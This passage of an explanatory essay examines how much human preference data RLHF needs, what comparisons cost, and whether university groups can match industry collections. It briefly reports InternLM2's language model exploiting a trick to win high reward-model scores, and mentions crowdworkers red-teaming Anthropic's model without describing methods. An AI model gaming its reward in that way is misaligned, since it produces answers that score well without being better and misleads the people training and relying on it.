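# The cost of human preference data and whether academic groups can match industry RLHF

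## What preference data is and how much has been collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. It is one part of post-training, which is all the training done after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. RLHF uses preference data, a collection of comparisons that each record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. AI companies have collected hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and Meta has collected over a million, whereas most university groups can afford thousands. Whether that gap keeps academic researchers from doing their own RLHF depends partly on what the published figures measure, and they do not all measure the same thing.

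Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, adds a practical reason: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Even when both responses are wrong, the model can learn from a judgement that one is less wrong.

### From one judgement to a trained model

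Summaries are the simplest example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one post, a dog owner has tried several flea treatments that failed. A drug named Comfortis works, but the owner has read about bad reactions to it. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist. Summary B avoids that mistake but says flatly that Comfortis is not a long-term solution, which slightly overstates the post. A paid annotator compares the two and marks on a nine-point scale how confident she is that one is better, but training uses only which one she preferred.

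Her choice becomes one training example for a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarise and added an output layer that produces the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores a and b, then

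P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula predicts that people choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If she chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the network is corrected more. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent.

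Real choices followed this curve fairly well in the one check a company has published. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' choices at Anthropic. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated; models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The predictions matched the choices for ordinary responses, but not when training pushed scores much higher. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert objects to representing preferences with single scores, because people's preferences drift, depend on framing and can run in a circle that no set of single scores can represent (A over B, B over C, C over A).

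The last stage needs no annotators. The language model writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm known as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

penalty = β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability of the response under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the main runs). Without the penalty, the model could produce text unlike anything the reward model had seen, for which the scores mean little. The reward model, trained on 64,832 human comparisons, scored a million attempts, about 15 for each comparison. Judges then preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the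 time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It replaces each response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with a multiple of log(p_new / p_old) for that response, so training on a comparison raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

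### What a published size counts

A dataset of 33,000 can be larger than one of 160,000. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, give the size of their reward-model data in prompts: 33,207 for training. For each prompt an annotator ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the yield per prompt rises quickly:

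| Responses ranked (K) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The total would be 199,242 pairs if every prompt had four responses and 1,195,452 if every prompt had nine. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the number of pairs is "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts, which suggests a few hundred thousand.

The pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. Once an annotator has put nine responses in strict order, the eight neighbouring pairs determine the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together during training as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got much better accuracy on held-out data by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

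A count of conversations in one paper and a count of comparisons in another can differ by a factor of four for the same amount of annotation. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues report (118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness) came from something like 40,000 conversations. Other projects collect a judgement only on the last turn. For harmlessness, Anthropic's workers were trying to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, so anyone training a harmless assistant has to reverse the label.

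Projects also treat close calls differently, and a total that includes near-ties holds less signal than its size suggests. Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's annotators could mark a response as "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 54.7 percent of such pairs in its helpfulness test set, barely above chance, compared with 80.7 percent of pairs where the annotator had called one response significantly better.

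Nor is a comparison a fixed quantity of reading. By Meta's count, the responses in OpenAI's summary data average 35 tokens and those in Meta's own data 234. Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts themselves, in dialogues that averaged almost four turns. (This is one reason why the price of a comparison varies so much.)

The number of comparisons also doesn't show how many people made them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. When Anthropic's researchers first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the data. Most pairs get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but they usually collected one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible.

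Papers often report different sizes for the same dataset. For OpenAI's summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports 92,000, and *Llama 2* reports 176,625. The two later papers may have included some of the evaluation comparisons that OpenAI released with the training data, but neither explains its figure. Later counts can also be lower. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, came with 19,578 comparisons, of which *Llama 2* counts 13,333. Because second-hand figures may be unreliable, the table below takes each size from the paper that first reported the data.

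### Published sizes since 2020

The largest figure in the table belongs to InternLM2, a family of models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes "up to 2.4 million binarized preference pairs" covering dialogue, poetry, code, mathematics and other fields. Only some of these are human judgements. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which uses the InternLM2 reward models as a baseline, describes their training data as a mixture of human-annotated and AI-generated samples but doesn't give the proportions.

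| Year | Data | Collected by | Size as first reported | Released? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | OpenAI | 64,832 comparisons | Yes | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2021 | Answers to questions, with web sources | OpenAI | 19,578 comparisons | Yes | *WebGPT* |
| 2022 | Rankings for InstructGPT | OpenAI | 33,207 training prompts, 4 to 9 responses each (about 0.2 to 1.2 million pairs, by arithmetic) | No known release | Ouyang and colleagues |
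| 2022 | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Anthropic | About 162,000 comparisons | Helpfulness data at publication, harmlessness data by 2023 | Bai and colleagues |
| 2023 | Helpfulness and safety dialogue for Llama 2 | Meta | 1,418,091 comparisons | No known release | *Llama 2* |
| 2024 | Mixed-field pairs for InternLM2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Up to 2.4 million pairs, human and AI-generated | No known release | *InternLM2 Technical Report* |

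Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are the largest count in the table collected entirely from human annotators. That is about 22 times the size of the summary dataset from three years earlier, but the task had also broadened from summarizing Reddit posts to answering almost any user prompt. The publicly released datasets are all much smaller, and an academic group that downloaded every one in the table would have about 250,000 comparisons, many of them between summaries.

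Collections that include forum data are much larger. Meta added more than a million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to its own annotations. Alibaba's Qwen group trained its reward model WorldPM on 15 million pairs from public forums, then trained it further on a smaller set. Nobody hired annotators to produce these forum pairs under a common set of instructions, so they should be counted separately from the comparisons that Meta or Anthropic paid for.

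For 2025 and 2026, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest release of human preference data. The newest dataset he lists from the series is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of human judgements across a range of tasks and languages. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams use judgements by AI models or ready-made reward models instead of human data.

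Companies mostly do not publish how many comparisons went into their newest commercial models. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements in those models is also unknown. The table therefore shows only what a handful of developers collected and chose to report, nearly all of it before the current generation of models. It does not show how much data was necessary.

The amount of preference data a company collects may not match the amount it needs. Meta gathered its comparisons in weekly batches because each new version of the model wrote differently, and a reward model loses accuracy on unfamiliar text. The 1.4 million comparisons are a running total over several versions, and the reward model was still improving with more data at the end. Meta may have needed more, or it may have stopped for reasons of time or money. Other companies may have collected more than they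 used. Lambert thinks it likely that companies have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model, and he expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Fixing a narrow problem can take very few comparisons. When InternLM2's developers caught the language model using a trick to earn high scores, 20 to 100 comparisons aimed at that trick were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding it.

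## Four answers to whether academic groups can keep up

People who work on RLHF give four answers to whether academic groups can keep up with companies. Some say they can't, because companies have data and staff that universities cannot get. Others say that a small number of well-chosen comparisons is enough, that AI models can do the judging for almost nothing, or that the public can build a shared collection of human judgements. These answers conflict less than they seem to, partly because "keeping up" can mean two things. A group may want to train a model that people like as much as a commercial one, or it may only want to learn something about how RLHF works by running experiments.

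### Companies keep buying fresh data

Much of the case for the companies' advantage is second-hand. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that people in industry often see human data as "a substantial moat and a major technical advantage".

One reason is that preference data goes out of date, which is why Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches. Researchers call data on-policy when the model in training, or a close predecessor, wrote both responses. Many popular public datasets instead mix responses from several models. By this argument, a university can't catch up by funding one big dataset, because it would soon need another.

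Money alone may not be enough. Data vendors, the companies that recruit and manage annotators, have more demand than they can meet, and Lambert writes that they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. He calls a contract of about $500,000 a smaller one. Customers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The default terms often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data, which is a problem for academics, whose colleagues need to check their work.

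Staffing is another constraint. Under a typical contract, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer has to train on each batch quickly enough to tell the vendor what to change. A first-time team may still be paying annotators in the last weeks to compare responses from a model it doesn't trust. In a July 2023 post on *Llama 2*, Lambert guessed that one to three people could produce a good instruction-tuned model, but that Meta's kind of RLHF needed at least six to ten, a number he expected to fall.

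Lambert's own advice is milder than the view he reports. He tells newcomers to try AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He also notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives companies finer control over how their products behave, which is one possible reason for paying so much for it. The industry view is therefore evidence of what companies believe. Their heavy spending is some evidence that the belief is right, but a company might also keep buying human data because it fears that its rivals are doing so.

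### A few good comparisons can do the work of many

Some comparisons give a reward model almost no information. Suppose a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and the two responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." It hardly matters which one the annotator picks, because both give the same answer. If the responses were "positive" and "neutral", her choice would show which label she thought was better.

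That example comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by Benjamin Van Roy's team at Google DeepMind. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair a person would prefer. The algorithm selects the pair for which those predictions vary most, and an annotator chooses between the two responses. Both the reward model and the language model are updated after every 64 choices, so each new set of pairs reflects what the models learned from the previous ones. In simulations, with a reward model standing in for the annotators, the team needed about a tenth of the usual number of choices.

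Applying this to universities is an inference, and there are obstacles. Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. The method also needs annotators on call, because each batch has to finish before the next can start. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, which would take about six years with a vendor that delivered once a week.

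A group that can't work this way could choose its comparisons from an existing pool. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) divides this into choosing which prompts to annotate and which responses to compare for each prompt. One of its experiments has a budget of 175 comparisons, which almost any research group could afford.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reduce human labelling in a different way. They work at Skywork AI, which releases its reward models openly. They blame the weakness of earlier open reward models on the data, which they consider too narrow, labelled by AI or poorly checked. Of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Tens of millions of comparisons are already public, and they think the missing work is to find out which labels to trust.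 Their annotators check a small share by hand. AI judges then label more pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong, using the hand-checked examples as a guide.

This project needed little human annotation, but its final reward models trained on 26 million pairs, so a university would need far more computing than the amount of annotation suggests. The annotators also look up facts and have code run before they decide. Each judgement therefore takes longer, and the cost of annotation falls by less than the number of comparisons does.

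### AI judges remove the price barrier

AI feedback means comparisons made by a language model instead of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reasoned that if an off-the-shelf model agrees with people often enough, its choices can replace theirs in training the reward model. After tests on summaries and dialogue, they called this approach "a viable alternative to RLHF that does not depend on human annotation". Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. He thinks this difference has opened RLHF experiments to people who could not afford them before.

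Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human or Synthetic?* that the two methods should be compared at equal cost, because a research group has a fixed amount of money to spend. Lee and colleagues had given both methods the same number of comparisons. Banerjee's group, at Georgia Tech, estimates that $400 buys about 307 human examples or 39,000 synthetic ones, in which an AI model writes the conversations as well as judging them. At those prices, a human example worth fifty synthetic ones would still be the worse purchase. They advise starting with synthetic data and saving human annotation for cases where the better results it can eventually reach are worth the price. This is close to Lambert's advice, although it comes from an academic group.

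The main worry about AI judges is that their mistakes are systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. If annotators pick the worse response a third of the time at random, their mistakes roughly cancel out over enough comparisons. If an AI judge leans towards longer responses, adding comparisons won't correct the bias, and training on them will make the model more long-winded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI model does. The result then depends on how closely the two match and how the difference affects training. According to the survey, many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

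AI judges also face a political objection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they take decisions about how a model should behave away from the people who contribute data and give those decisions to the judge and whoever writes its instructions. Making AI judges match average human choices more closely would not fully answer this objection, because it is about who decides.

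### The public can build its own supply

In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) were more concerned with who owns human data than with its price. They wrote that "monopolization of access to quality data" was holding back alignment research outside a few laboratories. They asked the public for help, and more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked conversations that anyone may use. No single university has to match a company's budget if enough people each do a little work.

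Kilcher and colleagues also argued that AI-generated data was a poor substitute for human data because the datasets of the time relied on fixed lists of instruction types and so lacked variety. That objection, which was about instructions and written answers, has not held up well. Lambert now thinks synthetic data has largely won out over human data for those uses, though he finds the results more mixed for comparisons.

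Volunteers may not need to do extra work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, note that companies collect and internally use people's conversations with their models, while open research lags behind. They built a browser extension that lets people rate these conversations and donate them. Users' reactions may also contain information that AI judges cannot supply, as the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims. But feedback from ordinary use needs sorting. In one example from that paper, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but a model shouldn't learn from it to give a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta.

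Shared data also goes out of date. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website, can keep comparing new models, which helps, but few of those models will be closely related to the one a university is training.

### Which answers can be true together

Most of these answers are compatible. The Skywork project combined three of them by drawing on more than 40 public sources, using people sparingly and having AI judges do much of the labelling. Lambert describes other work that sends the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model. He also reports that companies have an advantage in human data but recommends AI feedback to beginners. These positions are consistent because a beginner who wants to run experiments does not need the best product on the market.

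The strongest versions of these answers conflict. If AI judges can replace people completely, companies are overpaying for human data and volunteers are giving up their time for little. In Liu and colleagues' project, however, human checking helped most, and AI labelling without human examples hardly helped. If RLHF works well only with on-policy data, a shared dataset won't be enough, however large it gets. Mixing human and synthetic data may not be the best compromise either, since Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting a budget between them generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

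Five questions divide the four positions:

1. What does a comparison cost? At $1.30 each, 20,000 comparisons cost $26,000, which a research grant might cover. At $10 they cost $200,000. Neither figure includes the staff who manage the work.

2. How many comparisons does general-purpose training need? If careful selection saves as much with real people as it does in simulation, a university could aim far below Meta's 1.4 million.

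3. Can AI judges replace people, and on which tasks? They might be good enough for everyday chat and still fail on hard problems, or pass on biases that an evaluation by another AI judge would miss.

4. Can one group reuse comparisons that another group collected? The on-policy argument suggests that they lose value when the model changes. Liu and colleagues think that a lot of the value in public data is still there for anyone who cleans it up.

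5. Are comparisons still the scarce input? *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their own methods, finds that models now generate most of the training data in some projects. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert writes that people now also do much of their work on prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Liu and colleagues reply that simple rules often can't capture complex preferences, so some need for comparisons remains. But a university could get all the comparisons it wants and still be short of computing: Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 hours of GPU time to study models of only seven to eight billion parameters.

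## What a human comparison costs

Published prices for one human comparison range from 10 cents to $20. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost between $140,000 and $28 million. The prices differ this much mainly because they cover different work.

### Building the price from its parts

A group that hires its own crowdworkers (people who label data through an online platform) can estimate the price with a short formula:

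price per comparison = (minutes per judgement / 60) × hourly wage × people per comparison × (1 + platform fee) / share kept

The platform fee is what the platform charges on top of the workers' pay. The share kept is the fraction of comparisons left after the group removes near-ties and careless work.

Suppose a judgement takes 3 minutes, the wage is $15 an hour, three people judge each pair, the platform charges a 33 percent fee, and the group keeps 80 percent of the comparisons. Each judgement costs 75 cents in pay, so a comparison costs $2.25, or $2.99 with the fee. Allowing for the discarded comparisons, each one the group keeps costs $3.74, and 10,000 cost about $37,400.

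None of these inputs is a measurement. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Price per comparison |
|---|---|
| No change | $3.74 |
| 30 seconds per judgement | $0.62 |
| 10 minutes per judgement | $12.47 |
| One person per comparison | $1.25 |
| $30 an hour | $7.48 |
| No platform fee | $2.81 |
| 60 percent kept | $4.99 |

Differences in several inputs multiply. At a wage of $15 an hour, a comparison costs 12.5 cents if one person spends 30 seconds on it, with no fee and nothing discarded. At the same wage, it costs $12.47, about a hundred times as much, if three people spend 10 minutes each and the fee and discard rate match the original example.

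Cheap judgements may be poor value, though. Liu and colleagues compared three annotation methods, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Those who also had AI-written notes on what a good response should contain raised it to 72.1, and those who could also search the web and consult AI tools raised it to 74.2. The third method probably cost more per pair, because looking things up takes time, but it raised the score eight times as much as the first.

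One university project published enough detail to check the formula against an actual cost. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), from the University of California, Los Angeles, studied whether people's scores for single responses match their choices between pairs. The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $18 an hour. Four people judged each of 500 pairs, and four people scored each of 1,000 single responses. The 6,000 judgements cost $1,000, or about 17 cents each.

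At $18 an hour, 17 cents pays for 33 seconds of work, or less if the $1,000 included a platform fee. That short a time is believable because the responses averaged under 50 words. With four people per pair, a finished comparison cost about 67 cents if comparing took as long as scoring, or $1.00 if it took twice as long.

Even at those prices, the team considered its small human dataset too costly to expand, so it trained its reward models on AI judgements instead of the human data. It then spent another $1,000 on people to evaluate the finished models, which means a budget for the first round of labelling alone would have covered only half of its spending on human judgement.

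### What the published prices include

The lowest published range, 10 to 70 cents, comes from Liu and colleagues' project at Skywork AI. Each judgement took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That is about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, for a total of roughly $8,000 to $80,000.

Several things kept the price down. The pairs came from public datasets, so the company paid nobody to write prompts or hold conversations. AI models checked many of the factual, mathematical and coding answers in advance, which let the annotators work faster. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. A university could do the same with its own researchers, but their time would still be a cost, even if the annotation budget left it out.

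Nobody actually paid the 67 cents in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Lee and colleagues worked it out from Google Cloud's price list, which charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of classification work, with 50 words to a unit. They took the midpoint, about 11 cents per unit. A Reddit post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so

304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

The calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. The result also depends heavily on the length of the text. Banerjee and colleagues count an average of 1,052 tokens per example in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, about three times the 356 in the summary dataset. At the same prices, a comparison of that length would cost about $2.

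A figure from China is close to Google's. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotation at Tencent cost ¥6.3 per pair, a little under 90 cents at the time. Three annotators judged each pair, so one judgement cost about 30 cents. Nine responses to one prompt make 36 pairs, which at ¥6.3 each would cost about ¥227, but the paper gives the total as approximately ¥150. It doesn't explain the difference, though sorting nine responses together may be cheaper than judging 36 separate pairs.

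Lambert's estimates are much higher. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, a January 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he put human preference data at $5 to $20 per comparison, without giving a breakdown. He was writing about data for training general-purpose models. Much of that data comes from vendors, so the price probably covers recruiting, training and managing annotators, and the vendor's profit, as well as pay. The conversations are also longer than the texts in the Google and UCLA examples, and annotators may have to write the prompts themselves.

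His 2026 range, from a dollar to more than ten, is lower, but both ranges are rough estimates by one well-placed observer, so they aren't good evidence that prices have fallen. For a university, it is more useful to compare his prices with the ones below a dollar. A group that hires crowdworkers to judge short texts might pay those lower prices, but it would be unlikely to get the kind of data Meta bought.

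### Conversations, turns and comparisons

The $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues used as the price of a comparison, in their study of what a fixed budget buys, is really the cost of a conversation. It comes from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran the project, reported paying the workers at least $60,000. They counted roughly 39,000 conversations in their paper, and the public release contains about 45,000, so each conversation cost about $1.30 to $1.55, and Banerjee and colleagues used the low end.

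Banerjee's group calls this a replication cost, meaning what someone would plausibly pay to commission similar data today. It covers only labour. The group applies it to HelpSteer3 and to OpenAI's summary comparisons, but it is not what NVIDIA or OpenAI paid for them.

The true price could be lower or higher. In Anthropic's other dialogue data, a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. If the red-teaming conversations were similar, the labour cost was only 33 to 38 cents per comparison, and part of that paid workers to think up attacks. But $60,000 was a minimum, and it left out the staff who ran the project. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold for any price between $1.00 and $1.60, but the uncertainty is wider than that range. Their largest main purchase, 10,000 human examples, costs $13,000 at their price, but would cost $3,300 at 33 cents and $50,000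 at $5.

Lambert made a mistake of this kind in his first estimate for Llama 2. He had put the cost of Meta's preference data at around $20 million. Within days he cut it to about $8 million, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, explaining that he had confused prompts with turns. There were about four turns to each prompt, and he had left out the division. (Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, so he must have changed something else as well.)

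Lambert's first estimate, $20 million, works out to $14.10 for each of Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons. His corrected estimate works out to $5.64, near the bottom of the range he gave in 2025. Both totals are an outsider's guesses, so they can't independently confirm that range. The $20 million figure is two and a half times his corrected estimate, so by his own account, people who still quote it are overstating the cost of the data.

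A buyer comparing two quotes needs to know what each seller counts as one item. If a four-turn conversation costs a dollar, each comparison costs 25 cents when the annotator makes one at every turn, but a dollar when they make only one at the end, even though they read the same text in both cases.

### Buying from a vendor

Most universities would struggle to buy data the way companies do. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of a $500,000 contract, which would buy between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons at his 2025 prices.

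Some of the comparisons a group buys will be unusable. The early batches contain the most waste, because buyer and vendor are still finding out where the instructions are unclear. Suppose a group pays $10 each for 50,000 comparisons, then discards half of the first 15,000 and a tenth of the rest. The 39,000 it keeps have cost $12.82 each. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, but the discount is worth less than it seems because the buyer will probably discard much of that data.

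Vendors prefer well-known customers. This could help a famous university laboratory, whose business would be good publicity, but it does little for an ordinary department with one grant.

The buyer also needs staff and software before the first delivery. It has to agree on detailed instructions with the vendor, including how to handle awkward cases, and it needs a working copy of its model for the annotators to use. Lambert writes that the goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by week four or five. A buyer that falls behind can't easily postpone, because the vendor has already scheduled its annotators.

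Vendors may also fail to deliver. According to Lambert, customers have repeatedly had to threaten legal or financial action to get the data they had contracted for. A large company can handle such a dispute more easily than a research group whose grant is about to end.

A university can avoid some of this by recruiting annotators itself, as Bansal's team did, but its own staff then have to do the vendor's work. Suppose a researcher whose time costs $2,000 a week spends ten weeks writing instructions, testing workers and checking results. That $20,000 adds $2 per comparison to a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, but only 20 cents per comparison to a dataset of 100,000.

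### Fair pay and ethics review

Cutting wages is tempting because the price of a comparison falls in direct proportion. In the worked example, paying $18 an hour instead of $15 would raise the price from $3.74 to $4.49 and add about $7,500 to the cost of 10,000 comparisons. Paying $8.40 would cut the price to $2.09 and save about $16,500.

Bansal and colleagues state that they paid $18 an hour. It is hard to tell from the other prices what workers earned. If the cheapest pairs were also the quickest for Skywork's annotators, 10 cents for 10 seconds works out to roughly $36 an hour, and 70 cents for 5 minutes to $8.40. Liu and colleagues do not say that prices and times matched in this way, so these are not known wages. Still, a price per pair can be good or poor pay, depending on how long the pair takes.

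Paying per pair can also lower quality, because a worker loses money by stopping to check a fact, the kind of care that helped most in Skywork's own tests. Hourly pay removes that penalty, but the group may then pay more because people work slowly. The group also has to decide whether to pay for preparation. Bansal's 26 annotators studied solved examples and passed a qualification stage before they started. Paying each of them for half an hour of preparation at $18 an hour would cost $234, almost a quarter of the team's first $1,000 bill. People who fail the test also spend time on it.

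Ethics review usually adds more delay than expense. Universities commonly require board approval before research on people begins. A study of how annotators behave, such as Bansal's, is more likely to need approval than a project that only buys labels, though the rules vary. A group may also have to return to the board if it changes the task or the pay. That is awkward for RLHF, because the instructions tend to change after the first batches and the model changes with every round of training.

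### What the totals mean for a university

The table below multiplies four prices by three dataset sizes. Fifty cents falls within Skywork's range, $1.30 is Banerjee and colleagues' figure, and $5 and $20 are the ends of Lambert's 2025 range.

| Comparisons | At $0.50 | At $1.30 | At $5 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
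| 1.4 million | $700,000 | $1.82 million | $7 million | $28 million |

Bansal's team spent $2,000 in all on human judgement, and even the cheapest entry is two and a half times that. A funded group could probably afford 10,000 comparisons at the two lower prices, and perhaps at $5 each if data is the project's main expense. At $5, 100,000 comparisons would cost $500,000, as much as Lambert's example of a vendor contract. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3, which he calls a large academic project, cost more than $1 million without buying any human data. Adding those comparisons could have raised its cost by up to half.

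Almost no university group could afford to match Meta's total at any of these prices. Even at 50 cents per comparison, it would cost $700,000, not counting staff and computing.

Liu and colleagues offer a plan for a budget of $50,000. They divide the cost into three parts:

total = human price × human-checked pairs + AI price × AI-labelled pairs + filtering price × automatically filtered pairs

They assume 50 cents for a human-checked pair, 5 cents for a pair labelled by AI judges guided by human examples, and 1 cent for a pair filtered automatically. Spending everything on human checking would buy 100,000 pairs. They suggest instead 50,000 human-checked pairs, 500,000 AI-labelled pairs and several million filtered ones.

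The alternative doesn't fit the budget. The human-checked pairs cost $25,000 and the AI-labelled pairs cost another $25,000, which leaves nothing for filtering, at $10,000 per million pairs. A group could free up money for filtering by labelling fewer pairs with AI. It would be harder to adjust if human-checked pairs cost more than the assumed $0.50 each. At $1.30 a pair, $25,000 buys about 19,000 of them instead of 50,000, and at $5 it buys 5,000.

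## How many comparisons are needed

Five thousand comparisons may be plenty or far too few, depending on the training goal. Some research groups want a reward model that predicts which of two responses a person will choose. Others want a chat model that wins more comparisons than it did before. Companies want a general assistant that works well in every subject and language its users need, and that stays safe when someone tries to misuse it.

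A reward model only has to rank two responses correctly. Researchers score it by how often it picks the response people chose, and disagreement among people limits how high that score can go.

A chat model needs more from the data. Training pushes it towards high-scoring responses, including some that the reward model overrates, so the scores have to be right for text that no annotator judged. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Leo Gao and others, who showed with synthetic preferences that pushing too hard for high scores can make the responses worse. But a chat model can probably win many comparisons by changing a few habits, such as how it lays out an answer, and it may not need many examples to learn those.

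A general assistant has no such shortcut, because comparisons of Reddit summaries give little information about which of two medical answers is safer. Preference training can also make people, or a model standing in for them, like a chatbot much more while its exam results hardly change. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model three rounds of preference training. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 10.2 to 41.6. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, went from 62.6 to 63.2, and its score on the science questions in GPQA went from 32.4 to 32.5. School maths improved more, from 71.8 to 78.4.

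### Small budgets for a single task

For one narrow task, comparisons become worth including at around a thousand training examples. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did over 1,000 training runs, each with 100 to 20,000 examples divided between written answers for the model to imitate and comparisons for DPO. Below 1,000 examples, using only written answers worked best. Above that, a larger share of comparisons generally helped.

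How the budget was split between written answers and comparisons mattered about as much as its size. On summarisation, helpfulness and school maths, 1,250 written answers and 3,750 comparisons did as well as 15,000 written answers and 5,000 comparisons. Using only comparisons gave worse results, especially in maths, where the untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on worked examples before using comparisons fixed most of that problem.

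A university can afford these budgets. But Raghavendra and colleagues trained a separate model for each skill, with data chosen for that skill (the helpfulness comparisons came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2), and they excluded general-purpose conversation data. Adding up their four budgets would not give the price of an assistant, because skills in one model may help or hinder each other and an assistant needs many more than four.

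### What happens as the data grows

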